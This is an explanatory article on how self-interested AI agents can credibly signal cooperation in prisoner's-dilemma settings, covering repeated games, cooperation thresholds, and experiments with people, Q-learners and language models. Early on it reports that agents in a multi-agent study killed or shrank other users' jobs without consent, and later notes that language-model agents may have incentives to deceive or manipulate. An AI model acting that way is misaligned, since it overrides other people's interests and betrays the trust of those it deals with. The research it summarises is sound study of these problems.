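# How self-interested AI agents can signal willingness to cooperate and keep cooperation stable

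## The prisoner's dilemma, learning agents and what makes a signal credible

Cooperation between self-interested AI agents is a problem in both game theory and machine learning. It arises when AI systems, each pursuing its own objective or that of the person it works for, meet in a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent has some reason to act selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated. Each agent has to show its partner that it will cooperate if the partner does. Both then have to keep cooperating even though either could gain, at least briefly, by stopping.

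"Self-interested" describes an agent's objective and implies nothing about its character. An assistant that bargains hard on behalf of a charity is self-interested. Commercial demand is also a reason to expect such agents. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, supposes that most people and companies would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first.

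The Cooperative AI research programme goes back to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They objected that much multi-agent work in machine learning had gone into chess, Go and two-player poker, where players have no reason to cooperate because one side's gain is the other's loss. They also distinguished Cooperative AI from AI alignment, which concerns whether a machine does what its own principal intends. Cooperative AI takes each agent's preferences as given and studies how agents with different principals can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. A commentary in *Nature* followed in 2021. According to a University of Waterloo summary, it called for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, economists and others who study cooperation.

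By 2026 the question had become practical, because people now send separate agents into the same marketplaces, calendars and budgets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers for a week in a classified marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much worse a group can do when each person has a separate agent. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had a queue of jobs, and they shared an overnight computing budget too small to run them all. A single agent serving everyone, built on Claude Opus 5, reached 64% of the best attainable value. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. Selfishness explains only part of such gaps. In large teams, many agents never acted, and nobody took charge of deciding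 which jobs mattered most. But agents built on some of the other models also killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode.

### One round of the game

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the problem to two agents who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who are each offered leniency for confessing. The table lists the payoffs, with agent A's first.

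| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects on a cooperator earns the temptation payoff, T = 3, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Each agent earns the reward, R = 2, when both cooperate and the punishment, P = 1, when both defect. The order T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. R also exceeds the average of T and S (2 against 1.5), so a pair that meets repeatedly does better by cooperating every time than by taking turns exploiting each other.

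If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns A one point more in either case, which makes it a dominant action, and the same holds for B. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q. A's own cooperation lowers A's expected payoff by 1 and B's cooperation raises it by 2, so once A defects, only B can raise A's payoff further.

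A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in a single round. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because both agents rise from 1 to 2. Moving to mutual cooperation from an outcome in which A exploits B is not, because A falls from 3 to 2. The dilemma is that the only equilibrium is worse for both agents than mutual cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current language models with these payoffs, and all of them defected in the single round.

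*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) separates two reasons for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, and fear is the loss from being the only one to cooperate, P − S. Both equal 1 here. Reassurance can remove fear but not greed, because an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Letting one agent move first does not help either. The second mover faces the same choice between 3 and 2 after seeing the first cooperate, so a first mover that can foresee this defects. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, and both lose their harvests.

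### Repeated play

Repeated play can give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate, provided that neither knows which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in the final round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The usual model therefore ends the game at random. After each round, the same partners play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. δ can also be interpreted as the weight an agent places on the next round's payoff. With δ = 0.9, the expected length is ten rounds.

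In a repeated game, an agent can base its moves on what its partner did in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but it defects for the rest of the game once its partner has defected.

Suppose δ = 0.9 and each agent chooses between grim trigger and constant defection. Two grim-trigger agents expect 20 points each over the whole game, and two constant defectors expect 10 each. When a defector meets grim trigger, the defector gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 12, while its partner expects 9. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, because cooperating with a grim-trigger agent earns 20 and defecting against it earns only 12. Fear still is, because an agent that plays grim trigger against a defector gets 9 when it could have had 10 by defecting.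 Mutual grim trigger and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and which equilibrium a pair reaches depends on what each agent expects of the other, which signals can influence.

### Agents that learn

Much of the theory treats strategies as fixed. Most AI agents got theirs by learning, and they may go on learning while they interact.

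A reinforcement learner acts on a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation. Adjustable numbers called weights or parameters determine the policy. After the agent acts and receives a reward, its training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise expected reward. This usually takes thousands of repetitions; Baumann ran his prisoner's dilemmas for 4,000 episodes. A naive learner treats the other agents as fixed when it makes these adjustments. In the one-round game it drifts towards defection, because its payoff is 1 − p + 2q, where p is its own probability of cooperating and q is the other agent's, so lowering p raises the payoff whatever q is. A learning-aware agent accounts for how its own actions change what the other agent learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation illustrates the difference with puppy training, where the owner has to consider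 what the puppy will make of an incident as well as the incident itself.

Developers set a language-model agent's weights in training, partly by reinforcement learning, and the weights usually stay fixed while the agent is working. The agent therefore adapts mostly through in-context learning, which means it responds to the text in the current conversation, such as the record of earlier rounds or a partner's promise. It can adapt very quickly this way, since one sentence from a partner may change its next move. But it loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless somebody stores a record and supplies it next time.

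The difference between reinforcement learners and language models matters for signalling because they take in evidence differently. A reinforcement learner that observes only actions and rewards must encounter a signal and its consequences many times before the signal affects its policy. A language model can read an explanation of a signal it has never encountered, but a false explanation can mislead it.

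### Why looking cooperative proves little

An agent that plans to exploit its partner benefits from looking cooperative. In a single round, a defector earns 3 if its partner trusts it and 1 if its partner does not. In the ten-round example, the payoffs are 12 and 10. An agent gains from its partner's cooperation whatever it plans to do itself, so cooperators and exploiters both want their partners to believe the message "I will cooperate." Such a message is called cheap talk because sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Here, a partner cannot use the message alone to tell which kind of agent it has met.

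The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of evolving populations called the "secret handshake", which it credits to the economist Arthur Robson. In a population of constant defectors, a few newcomers give a recognisable signal, cooperate with anyone else who gives it and defect on everyone who does not. They do as well as the defectors when they meet them and better when they meet each other, so they take over. Deceivers who give the signal but defect anyway then displace them. Robson concluded that in the prisoner's dilemma such a signal could only delay universal defection. Later work by Santos and colleagues found, however, that when several signals are available, a new one can revive cooperation after the old one has lost its value, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection.

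The handshake failed because deceivers could copy it at no loss to themselves. A credible signal is a message or act that an agent would not benefit from sending if it were unwilling or unable to cooperate. Credibility therefore depends on how the incentives to send the signal differ between agents that will cooperate and agents that won't, not on whether the words are sincere. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises the safety concern that language-model agents may have an incentive to deceive or manipulate when they have no credible way to commit themselves.

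### Where credibility can come from

One source of credibility is the sacrifice a signal requires. Dafoe and colleagues give the standard example of a good grade in an arduous course, which is informative because a student without the aptitude would find it too hard to earn. The running game shows how large the sacrifice must be. Suppose an agent can give up c points before play begins, and its partner plays grim trigger if it sees this and defects if it does not. An agent that will leave after one round gains 2 points from being trusted (3 instead of 1), while one that expects ten rounds gains 10 (20 instead of 10). Giving up any c between 2 and 10 is therefore worthwhile only for the agent that will stay. A c of 1 would deter neither agent. The drawback is that an agent that intends to cooperate must lose points to show it.

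A binding commitment restricts an agent's later actions or payoffs in a way the agent cannot undo alone. Some commitments remove an option, and others attach a penalty to it. In the running game, any penalty above 1 on defection makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. The content of the commitment matters as much as its strength. An agent that binds itself to cooperate unconditionally lets its partner get 3 points by defecting. If it instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if the partner does, the partner gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which removes the dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one party can seldom build such a conditional commitment by itself, so most of those in use are probably contracts or other arrangements that need several parties' consent.

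A third possibility is to let the partner inspect the agent's decision procedure. People can announce an intention and later abandon it, but a commitment written into a program that another program can read before play is harder to go back on, provided it is the program that will actually choose the move. However, if each program must determine the other's move before choosing its own, both may run forever without choosing.

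Finally, the threat of losing future cooperation can make a signal credible. An agent that defects on a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.9 gains 1 point immediately and loses an expected 9 later. A record of past conduct can extend the threat to new partners, so that a good reputation serves as a kind of collateral in one-time encounters. The threat requires no contract or outside enforcer, but it does not deter an agent that is about to leave or one that can return under another name. Even for an agent that stays, it works only if the future cooperation at stake is worth more than the immediate gain from defecting, which the agent can calculate from δ and the four payoffs before it sends any signal.

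## Checking that cooperation can pay before signalling it

An agent should check that cooperation could last before it gives anything up to show that it is willing to cooperate. In *Establishing Cooperation Without Pre-Play Communication*, Calvert (1998) bases his model of who should cooperate first on the premise that nobody will want to signal if the pair could not keep cooperation going even when both stand to gain from it. To make this check, the agent needs δ, the four payoffs, and an estimate of how likely its partner is to reciprocate.

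### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose B plays grim trigger. If A cooperates throughout, it earns R in every round. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so A expects R/(1 − δ) in total. If A defects in the first round, it gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good for A if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

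δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running game, the threshold for δ is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, which means an average of two rounds. At δ = 0.4, A expects 3.33 from cooperating and 3.67 from defecting. At δ = 0.8, it expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. Defecting in a later round instead doesn't change the comparison, because A faces the same expected payoffs in every round the pair reaches by cooperating.

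If the condition fails, no other strategy can sustain full cooperation. Grim trigger already holds a defector to P for the rest of the game, and no punishment can be harsher, since any agent can secure at least P by defecting. Better terms can still help. For example, raising R from 2 to 2.5 would lower the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4.

If the condition holds, cooperation is possible, but so are many other outcomes. The folk theorem, a family of results from the 1970s and 1980s, applies to any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that gives each agent more than it can guarantee itself. When δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium yields those averages using only punishments that the agents would have reason to carry out. In the running game, each agent can guarantee itself 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2, qualifies. So does an arrangement in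 which B always cooperates and A defects every third round, which gives A an average of 2.33 and B 1.33.

Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, however high δ is. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

### Allowing for doubt about the partner

The grim-trigger condition does not include the sucker's payoff S because its derivation assumes that A is certain of B's strategy. An agent that has just met its partner is not certain. The simplest way to model this uncertainty is to suppose that B either plays grim trigger or always defects, and that A chooses between the same two strategies. The table gives A's expected total payoffs at δ = 0.8.

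| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 10 | 4 |
| **A always defects** | 7 | 5 |

Playing grim trigger gains A 3 points if B is a conditional cooperator and loses A 1 point if B is not. If q is the probability that B is a conditional cooperator, grim trigger is the better choice when 3q ≥ 1 − q, which means q is at least 1/4. For other values of δ in the running game, q must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 1 at δ = 1/2, so A must be certain that B is a conditional cooperator, and it falls to 1/9 at δ = 0.9.

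B faces the same calculation about A, and a signal from A can help. Suppose B thinks that only one in ten agents like A would reciprocate. At δ = 0.8, B will defect, but a signal that raised its estimate above one in four would make cooperation the better choice. At δ = 0.4, no signal could make B cooperate, because B would defect even if it were certain that A would reciprocate.

Economists often use even odds as a benchmark. They call cooperation risk-dominant if grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection against a partner that is equally likely to play either. Adding up each strategy's payoffs against the two kinds of partner gives

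R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

The numerator is the sum of greed, T − R, and fear, P − S. In the running game the threshold is 2/3, or an average of three rounds, compared with 1/2 for an agent that is certain its partner is a cooperator. The benchmark assumes a 50% chance that the partner is a cooperator. The actual share of cooperators may differ, and an agent with a better estimate should use that instead.

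### Occasional meetings and pooled dealings

Many partners do not deal with each other in every period. Two purchasing agents might both be active every day but have business together only on some days. Calvert proves a lemma for this case. Suppose a dealing comes up in each period with probability p, and agents give the next period a weight of δ. The next dealing might come after one period, with probability p, or after two, with probability (1 − p)p, and so on. Weighting each possibility by how far away it is and adding them up gives the effective weight on the next dealing:

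δp/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.3, this is 0.73. An agent that used 0.9 instead would badly overestimate how much its partner would lose by defecting.

Two agents with more than one kind of dealing can raise the figure by pooling, which means that each agent responds to a defection in one dealing by ending cooperation in all of them. Calvert's example has two dealings, and only one can come up in any period. Suppose the first comes up with probability 0.3 and, when it does not, the second comes up with probability 0.3. The second then occurs in 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of periods, and one or the other occurs in 0.51. If both dealings have the running game's payoffs, the results are as follows.

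| Dealings | Share of periods | Effective δ | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Second alone | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Pooling increases what a defector loses without increasing what it gains. The defector still gets only 1 extra point, because its partner can respond before the next dealing of either kind, but it loses future cooperation in both. This can make cooperation possible where neither dealing would support it alone. If each probability were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the effective weights would be 0.47 and 0.45 separately, which are both too low, but 0.63 together, which is enough. But if two identical dealings always came up at the same time, an agent could defect in both at once, and pooling would not lower the threshold.

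Pooling two dealings can also delay cooperation and make it fragile. When neither dealing can support cooperation alone, each agent must stand to gain in both. Calvert therefore expects a pair to defect in the first dealing until the second has come up and each has had a chance to show that it wants to cooperate there too. If they cooperate earlier, hoping the second dealing will work out, and one of them turns out to have nothing to gain from it, cooperation in the first also collapses. Pooling is easier when one dealing is frequent enough to sustain cooperation by itself, since the threat of ending that cooperation can then also protect cooperation in a rarer dealing.

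### What predicts cooperation among people

Economists have tested these thresholds by paying people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending, usually many games in a row with changing partners. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 participants. Beginners hardly responded to how likely the game was to continue. For one set of payoffs, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 was estimated to increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it also fell to low levels as players gained experience.

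In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder extended this data to 161 laboratory sessions and sorted the sessions by both thresholds.

| Continuation probability | In the running game | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the grim-trigger threshold | Below 1/2 | 20 | 10.5% |
| Between the two thresholds | 1/2 to 2/3 | 28 | 18.6% |
| Above the risk-dominance threshold | Above 2/3 | 113 | 53.6% |

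The largest jump in cooperation comes at the risk-dominance threshold, so doubt about the partner seems to matter to people about as much as the theory implies. One experiment in the survey used the running game at δ = 0.75, with S lowered from 0 to −7. The grim-trigger threshold stayed at 1/2, but players had to be 80% sure that their partner would cooperate, up from 33%, and cooperation was very low.

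Another experiment in the survey, with S at its usual 0 and the same δ, suggests how many partners might be willing to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette report an estimate that 21% of participants played grim trigger, 40% played tit-for-tat, 30% always defected, and 9% defected first and then copied their partner. An estimated 61% would therefore cooperate from the start, well above the required third. When the experimenters doubled both greed and fear, the required belief rose to two thirds and the share who would cooperate from the start fell to 22%. These figures come from two sessions with 50 people in all, so they are a rough guide at best.

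Cooperation is far from assured even above the risk-dominance threshold. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that cooperation tended to grow over a session only when δ exceeded the threshold by more than 0.15, which in the running game means a δ above about 0.82. At δ = 0.8, the game falls just short of this, in a range where first-round cooperation stayed near 50% and average cooperation varied from 15% to 70% across sessions.

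They explain the spread with a simple model of learning. A player grows more likely to open with the move that has paid well in earlier games, and the rest of each game mostly follows from its opening. In the data, people cooperated 97% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 5% after mutual defection. Far above the threshold, opening with cooperation pays better, so players learn to do it. Just above it, the two openings pay about equally, and a group's early luck with partners and game lengths can decide whether it ends up cooperating. In sessions not used to fit it, the six-parameter model predicted cooperation at least as well as the standard machine-learning methods they tried.

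These are all two-player results, and cooperation is harder in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation fell as they added players, even though they chose payoffs that kept the minimum δ for cooperation constant.

### Learning algorithms and language models

The thresholds follow from the payoffs, so they apply to any agent that tries to maximise those payoffs. The laboratory percentages describe people who knew δ, saw every move and had a lifetime of experience dealing with others. Whether an AI agent behaves similarly depends on the kind of agent and has to be tested.

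The best-studied artificial players are Q-learners, reinforcement learners that keep a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation. A Q-learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the table after each payoff. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered only the previous round, running million-round games under 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ and learning settings. He then compared them with people in 24 versions of the game from Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. Once the people had played about seven games, their cooperation rates and those of the Q-learners correlated above 0.8.

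This is good evidence that similar conditions favour cooperation in people and Q-learners, but it does not show that they cooperate equally often. Schaefer compared the share of people who cooperated in the first round with the share of Q-learner pairs that ended up with strategies able to restore cooperation after mutual defection. He also matched each human experiment to simulations with similar values on two summary measures of the incentives, not to simulations of exactly the same game.

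*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gave people and Q-learners the same games and found widely different levels of cooperation. With the Q-learners' standard learning settings, people cooperated more in all twelve combinations of R and δ, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. One of the twelve had T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, with δ = 0.75, which is above both the grim-trigger threshold of 0.4 and the risk-dominance threshold of about 0.61. In that game, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners 0.35%. Q-learners that explored far more cooperated more than people, but only when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. An agent that knows its partner is a learning algorithm should therefore not infer from favourable payoffs that the partner has learned to cooperate.

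A language model can be told the discount factor δ, the weight on future payoffs, and act on it without first playing a million rounds, but early models do not seem to have responded to it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews experiments in which GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates whatever the continuation probability, and GPT-4 did not respond to changes in it either. Later models did better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where language-model agents played a donation game in which one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more as δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99.

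Anwar and Georgalos also ran an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 at δ = 0.8. By the belief calculation for their payoffs, cooperating made sense for a player who was only about 27% sure that the partner would cooperate conditionally. The model opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and almost never defected first. Yet people who could not exchange messages with it cooperated in only 49% of rounds. The future was long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile and the model was willing to cooperate, so people probably lacked a reason to expect that it would.

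What people know about a machine's objective may also matter. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that the theoretical threshold predicted people's choices better when their partner was a profit-maximising algorithm than when it was one that imitated humans.

### A checklist before signalling

1. Both agents gain. Each must do better from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection by its own payoffs. If their payoffs or their weights on the future differ, each has to pass the tests below with its own numbers.
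2. Each agent can observe what the other did, and soon enough to respond. If a defection in the running game stays hidden for one extra round, the defector collects 3 points twice, and the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Mistaken observations make matters harder still.
3. There is enough future. After allowing for how often the partners meet, δ should be at least (T − R)/(T − P), and preferably well above (T + P − R − S)/(T − S). If it is too low, the agents can pool their dealings, change the payoffs or look for a binding contract.
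4. A plausible share of partners would reciprocate. In the running game that share is (1 − δ)/δ, and the best evidence for it is how similar agents have behaved in similar games.

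## Signalling by cooperating first

An agent can show that it is willing to cooperate by cooperating before it knows what its partner will do. The agents need no common language, but the partner has to see the move. In the running game, an agent that cooperates gives up one point whatever its partner does. It can earn the point back only if it stays past this round and its move persuades its partner to cooperate later. A partner that sees the move therefore has some reason to think that the agent values future cooperation.

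Even a clear signal can fail at first. Calvert considers an agent playing grim trigger that cooperates alone in the first round, then goes back to defecting just as its partner responds by cooperating. By then, each has cooperated alone once. He thinks such a pair will probably end up cooperating, because an agent that has seen its partner make one concession has little reason to assume that partner won't make another. A bigger obstacle is that either agent may hold out for a pattern in which it cooperates only every other round while its partner always cooperates.

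### The belief an agent needs to go first

Calvert sets this bargaining problem aside and models uncertainty about whether the partner gains anything from cooperation. Mutual defection is worth 0, exploiting a cooperator earns α, and cooperating with a defector earns −β. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to an agent that benefits from it and −1 to one that does not. Each agent knows whether it benefits and believes that its partner does with probability p. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the running game gives α = 2 and β = 1.

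The agents in the model sustain cooperation through "tit for tat with apologies". An agent that defected while its partner cooperated must cooperate once while the partner defects, and then both cooperate. If A signals in round 1 and B does not, B can respond by cooperating alone in round 2, and mutual cooperation starts in round 3.

Take B's answer first. B has seen A cooperate and concludes that A benefits from cooperation. Answering costs B β in round 2 and earns it 1 in every later round, so B should answer if

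−β + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0, or δ ≥ β/(1 + β).

In the running game this is 1/2, the same as the grim-trigger threshold. B has no reason to delay, since waiting only postpones the benefits and A will take continued defection to mean that B has nothing to gain.

Now suppose A does not expect B to signal in round 1. If A does not signal either, cooperation never starts and A gets 0. If A signals, it loses β immediately. With probability p, B answers in round 2, which gives A a payoff of α, and mutual cooperation follows. A should signal if

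−β + δp(α + δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 0,

which means that p must be at least

P = β(1 − δ)/(δ² + αδ(1 − δ)).

The calculation changes if A expects B to signal in round 1, provided B benefits from cooperation. If A signals too, it gets 1 in every round with probability p and loses β once otherwise. If A waits, then with probability p it gets α in round 1, pays β for its apology in round 2 and cooperates from round 3. Signalling is at least as good as waiting if

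p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)β ≥ p(α − βδ + δ²/(1 − δ)),

which means that p must be at least

Q = β/((1 + δ)(1 + β) − α).

In the running game with δ = 0.8, P is 0.21 and Q is 0.63. When p is between these values, A wants to signal if B will not, and otherwise to wait. The table shows A's expected gain over permanent mutual defection when p = 0.5. The columns show what B would do in round 1 if B benefits from cooperation.

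| | B would signal | B would wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A signals** | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| **A waits** | 2.2 | 0 |

Each agent would prefer that the other go first, but going first is much better than missing the opportunity to cooperate. If A and B have different beliefs about each other, the more confident agent may have to go first. For example, if A thinks there is an 80% chance that B benefits from cooperation, and B thinks there is a 40% chance that A does, A signals and B waits.

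When an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector, its best choice can depend on whether it expects the other agent to signal. Setting β = 3, which corresponds to lowering S from 0 to −2 in the running game, raises P to 0.625 and lowers Q to 0.577. At p = 0.6, A would lose 0.12 on average by signalling alone. If A expects B to signal, it earns 1.8 by signalling and 1.68 by waiting. Waiting is less attractive than before because a latecomer bears the same high β when it apologises. When p is between Q and P, the agents either both signal or both hold back, so a shared expectation matters more than having one agent take the lead.

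A larger α makes waiting more tempting when the partner is about to signal, but it also increases what a lone signaller receives from an apology. With δ = 0.9 and β = 8, raising α from 2 to 6 lowers P from 0.81 to 0.59 and raises Q from 0.53 to 0.72.

The model's weak point is its assumption that an agent with nothing to gain from mutual cooperation will never cooperate. In the running game, a patient exploiter could lose 1 by signalling in round 1, gain 2 when B apologises in round 2, and gain another 2 by defecting on B in round 3. At δ = 0.8, this beats constant defection when p is above about 0.35, even if B never cooperates again. The risk of a loss therefore makes cooperating first a credible signal only if exploiters are too impatient, or too likely to leave, to wait for the reward.

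### Why two willing agents may both wait

In *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Harrington and Zhao (2012) build that impatience into their model. A patient agent has a δ high enough to sustain cooperation, while an impatient one cares only about the current round and always defects. In the running game, an exploiter with any δ below 1/2 would also have no reason to imitate a patient agent, because it would give up 1 point now to gain at most 2 in the next round. One cooperative move therefore proves that the mover is patient. If both agents are patient, they then play grim trigger from the next round.

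One of their worked examples uses the running game's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each. At δ = 0.8, an agent that expects no signal from its partner should go first only if it puts the chance that the partner is patient above 37.5%. This threshold is well above Calvert's 21% because the partner makes no apology. The first mover has to cooperate again in round 2 to find out whether its partner will join in, so it loses a point in each of the first two rounds if the partner is impatient and gets no bonus if the partner is patient.

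Above 37.5%, a patient agent would wait if it knew that a patient partner was about to cooperate, and would cooperate if it knew that the partner was going to wait. Harrington and Zhao therefore study an equilibrium in which patient agents randomise in each round until one of them cooperates. Each round of mutual defection is mild evidence that the partner is impatient, so a patient agent becomes less confident that its partner is patient and less likely to cooperate first. The table applies their formula, starting from a 50% belief that the partner is patient.

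| Round, if nobody has cooperated yet | Belief that the partner is patient | Chance that a patient agent cooperates | Chance that at least one of two patient agents does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.4% | 16% |
| 5 | 43% | 4.3% | 8% |
| 10 | 39% | 1.6% | 3% |

The agents never give up entirely, because the belief approaches 37.5% without reaching it. But their chance of cooperating first shrinks so fast that two patient agents have a 36% chance of never cooperating. The 36% follows from Bayes' rule. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 37.5% to odds of 0.6 to 1. For endless defection to lower the odds only that far, a patient agent must have a 60% chance of never going first, so the chance that neither of two patient agents ever does is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The same calculation gives 81% for a starting belief of 40% and about 2% for a starting belief of 80%, so modest prior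 evidence about the partner makes a large difference.

The result depends on which equilibrium the agents are in. Harrington and Zhao chose this one because real firms and experimental subjects often take time to start cooperating, not because it is best for the agents. In another equilibrium of the same game, every patient agent cooperates in round 1, and everyone treats a defection in that round as proof of impatience. No one then gains by waiting for the partner to reveal itself, because the partner offers no second chance, and a belief of 25% is enough. A later deadline would not have this effect. If patient agents were sure to cooperate in round 10, for example, each would prefer to wait in round 9, so they could not be randomising until then.

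Delay also depends on fear, the loss from cooperating alone. When cooperating alone leaves an agent no worse off than mutual defection, the chance that a patient agent starts cooperating stays constant from round to round, and two patient agents almost surely cooperate eventually. Harrington and Zhao analyze such a case in which the two agents split the gains unevenly. The agent with the larger share is less likely to cooperate first, because its partner must do so more often to keep it indifferent between cooperating and waiting.

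An agent may have to signal more than once, because its circumstances change. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2016) models a joint investment in which one agent's cost of contributing switches between low and high, and only that agent observes it. The informed agent invests when its cost is low, and its partner copies its previous move. When the cost falls, the informed agent therefore invests alone for a round, and when it rises, the partner does. By defecting alone, the informed agent can honestly signal that cooperation is temporarily wasteful. The partner tolerates these defections but counts them, to stop the informed agent from abusing this tolerance. If the agents interact so often that the cost rarely changes between rounds, the losses from rounds in which only one of them invests become negligible.

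### When exploiters imitate cooperators

Imitation can sometimes sustain cooperation. If both agents know which round is the last, the standard argument implies that they will defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about whether an agent is selfish can change this. Suppose B thinks there is a probability ε that A can only play tit-for-tat. A is in fact selfish, but if it ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, B will know that A is selfish, and both will defect in every remaining round. A therefore gains at most α, once, by revealing itself. As long as B still has its doubt, imitating tit-for-tat is worth roughly ε for each remaining round, less a fixed amount, so A does better by imitating when enough rounds remain.

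In Calvert's notation, a selfish A is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than (2α + 4β + 2ε)/ε rounds remain. In the running game, this threshold is 82 rounds when ε = 10%. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so A may keep imitating until much closer to the end. The number of rounds in which either agent defects also has a limit that doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a long enough game they cooperate nearly all the time.

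Even if B knows that A is selfish, both still gain by acting as if B believed A might be a tit-for-tat player, as long as A is unsure whether B knows. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor of how people played.

A partner's early cooperation in such a game is therefore useful but reveals little about its type. It is weak evidence of what the partner will do in the last few rounds, or when much more is suddenly at stake.

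### Starting with small stakes

A common way to limit the risk of going first is to start with a small stake, but untrustworthy agents can then imitate trustworthy ones at little risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy agents can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of his model. In both rounds, untrustworthy agents have the running game's payoffs, each reduced by 1, while trustworthy agents get 2 from mutual cooperation and only 1 from exploiting a cooperator. A patient self-interested agent facing grim trigger is in much the same position as these trustworthy agents, since it gains more by cooperating than by defecting.

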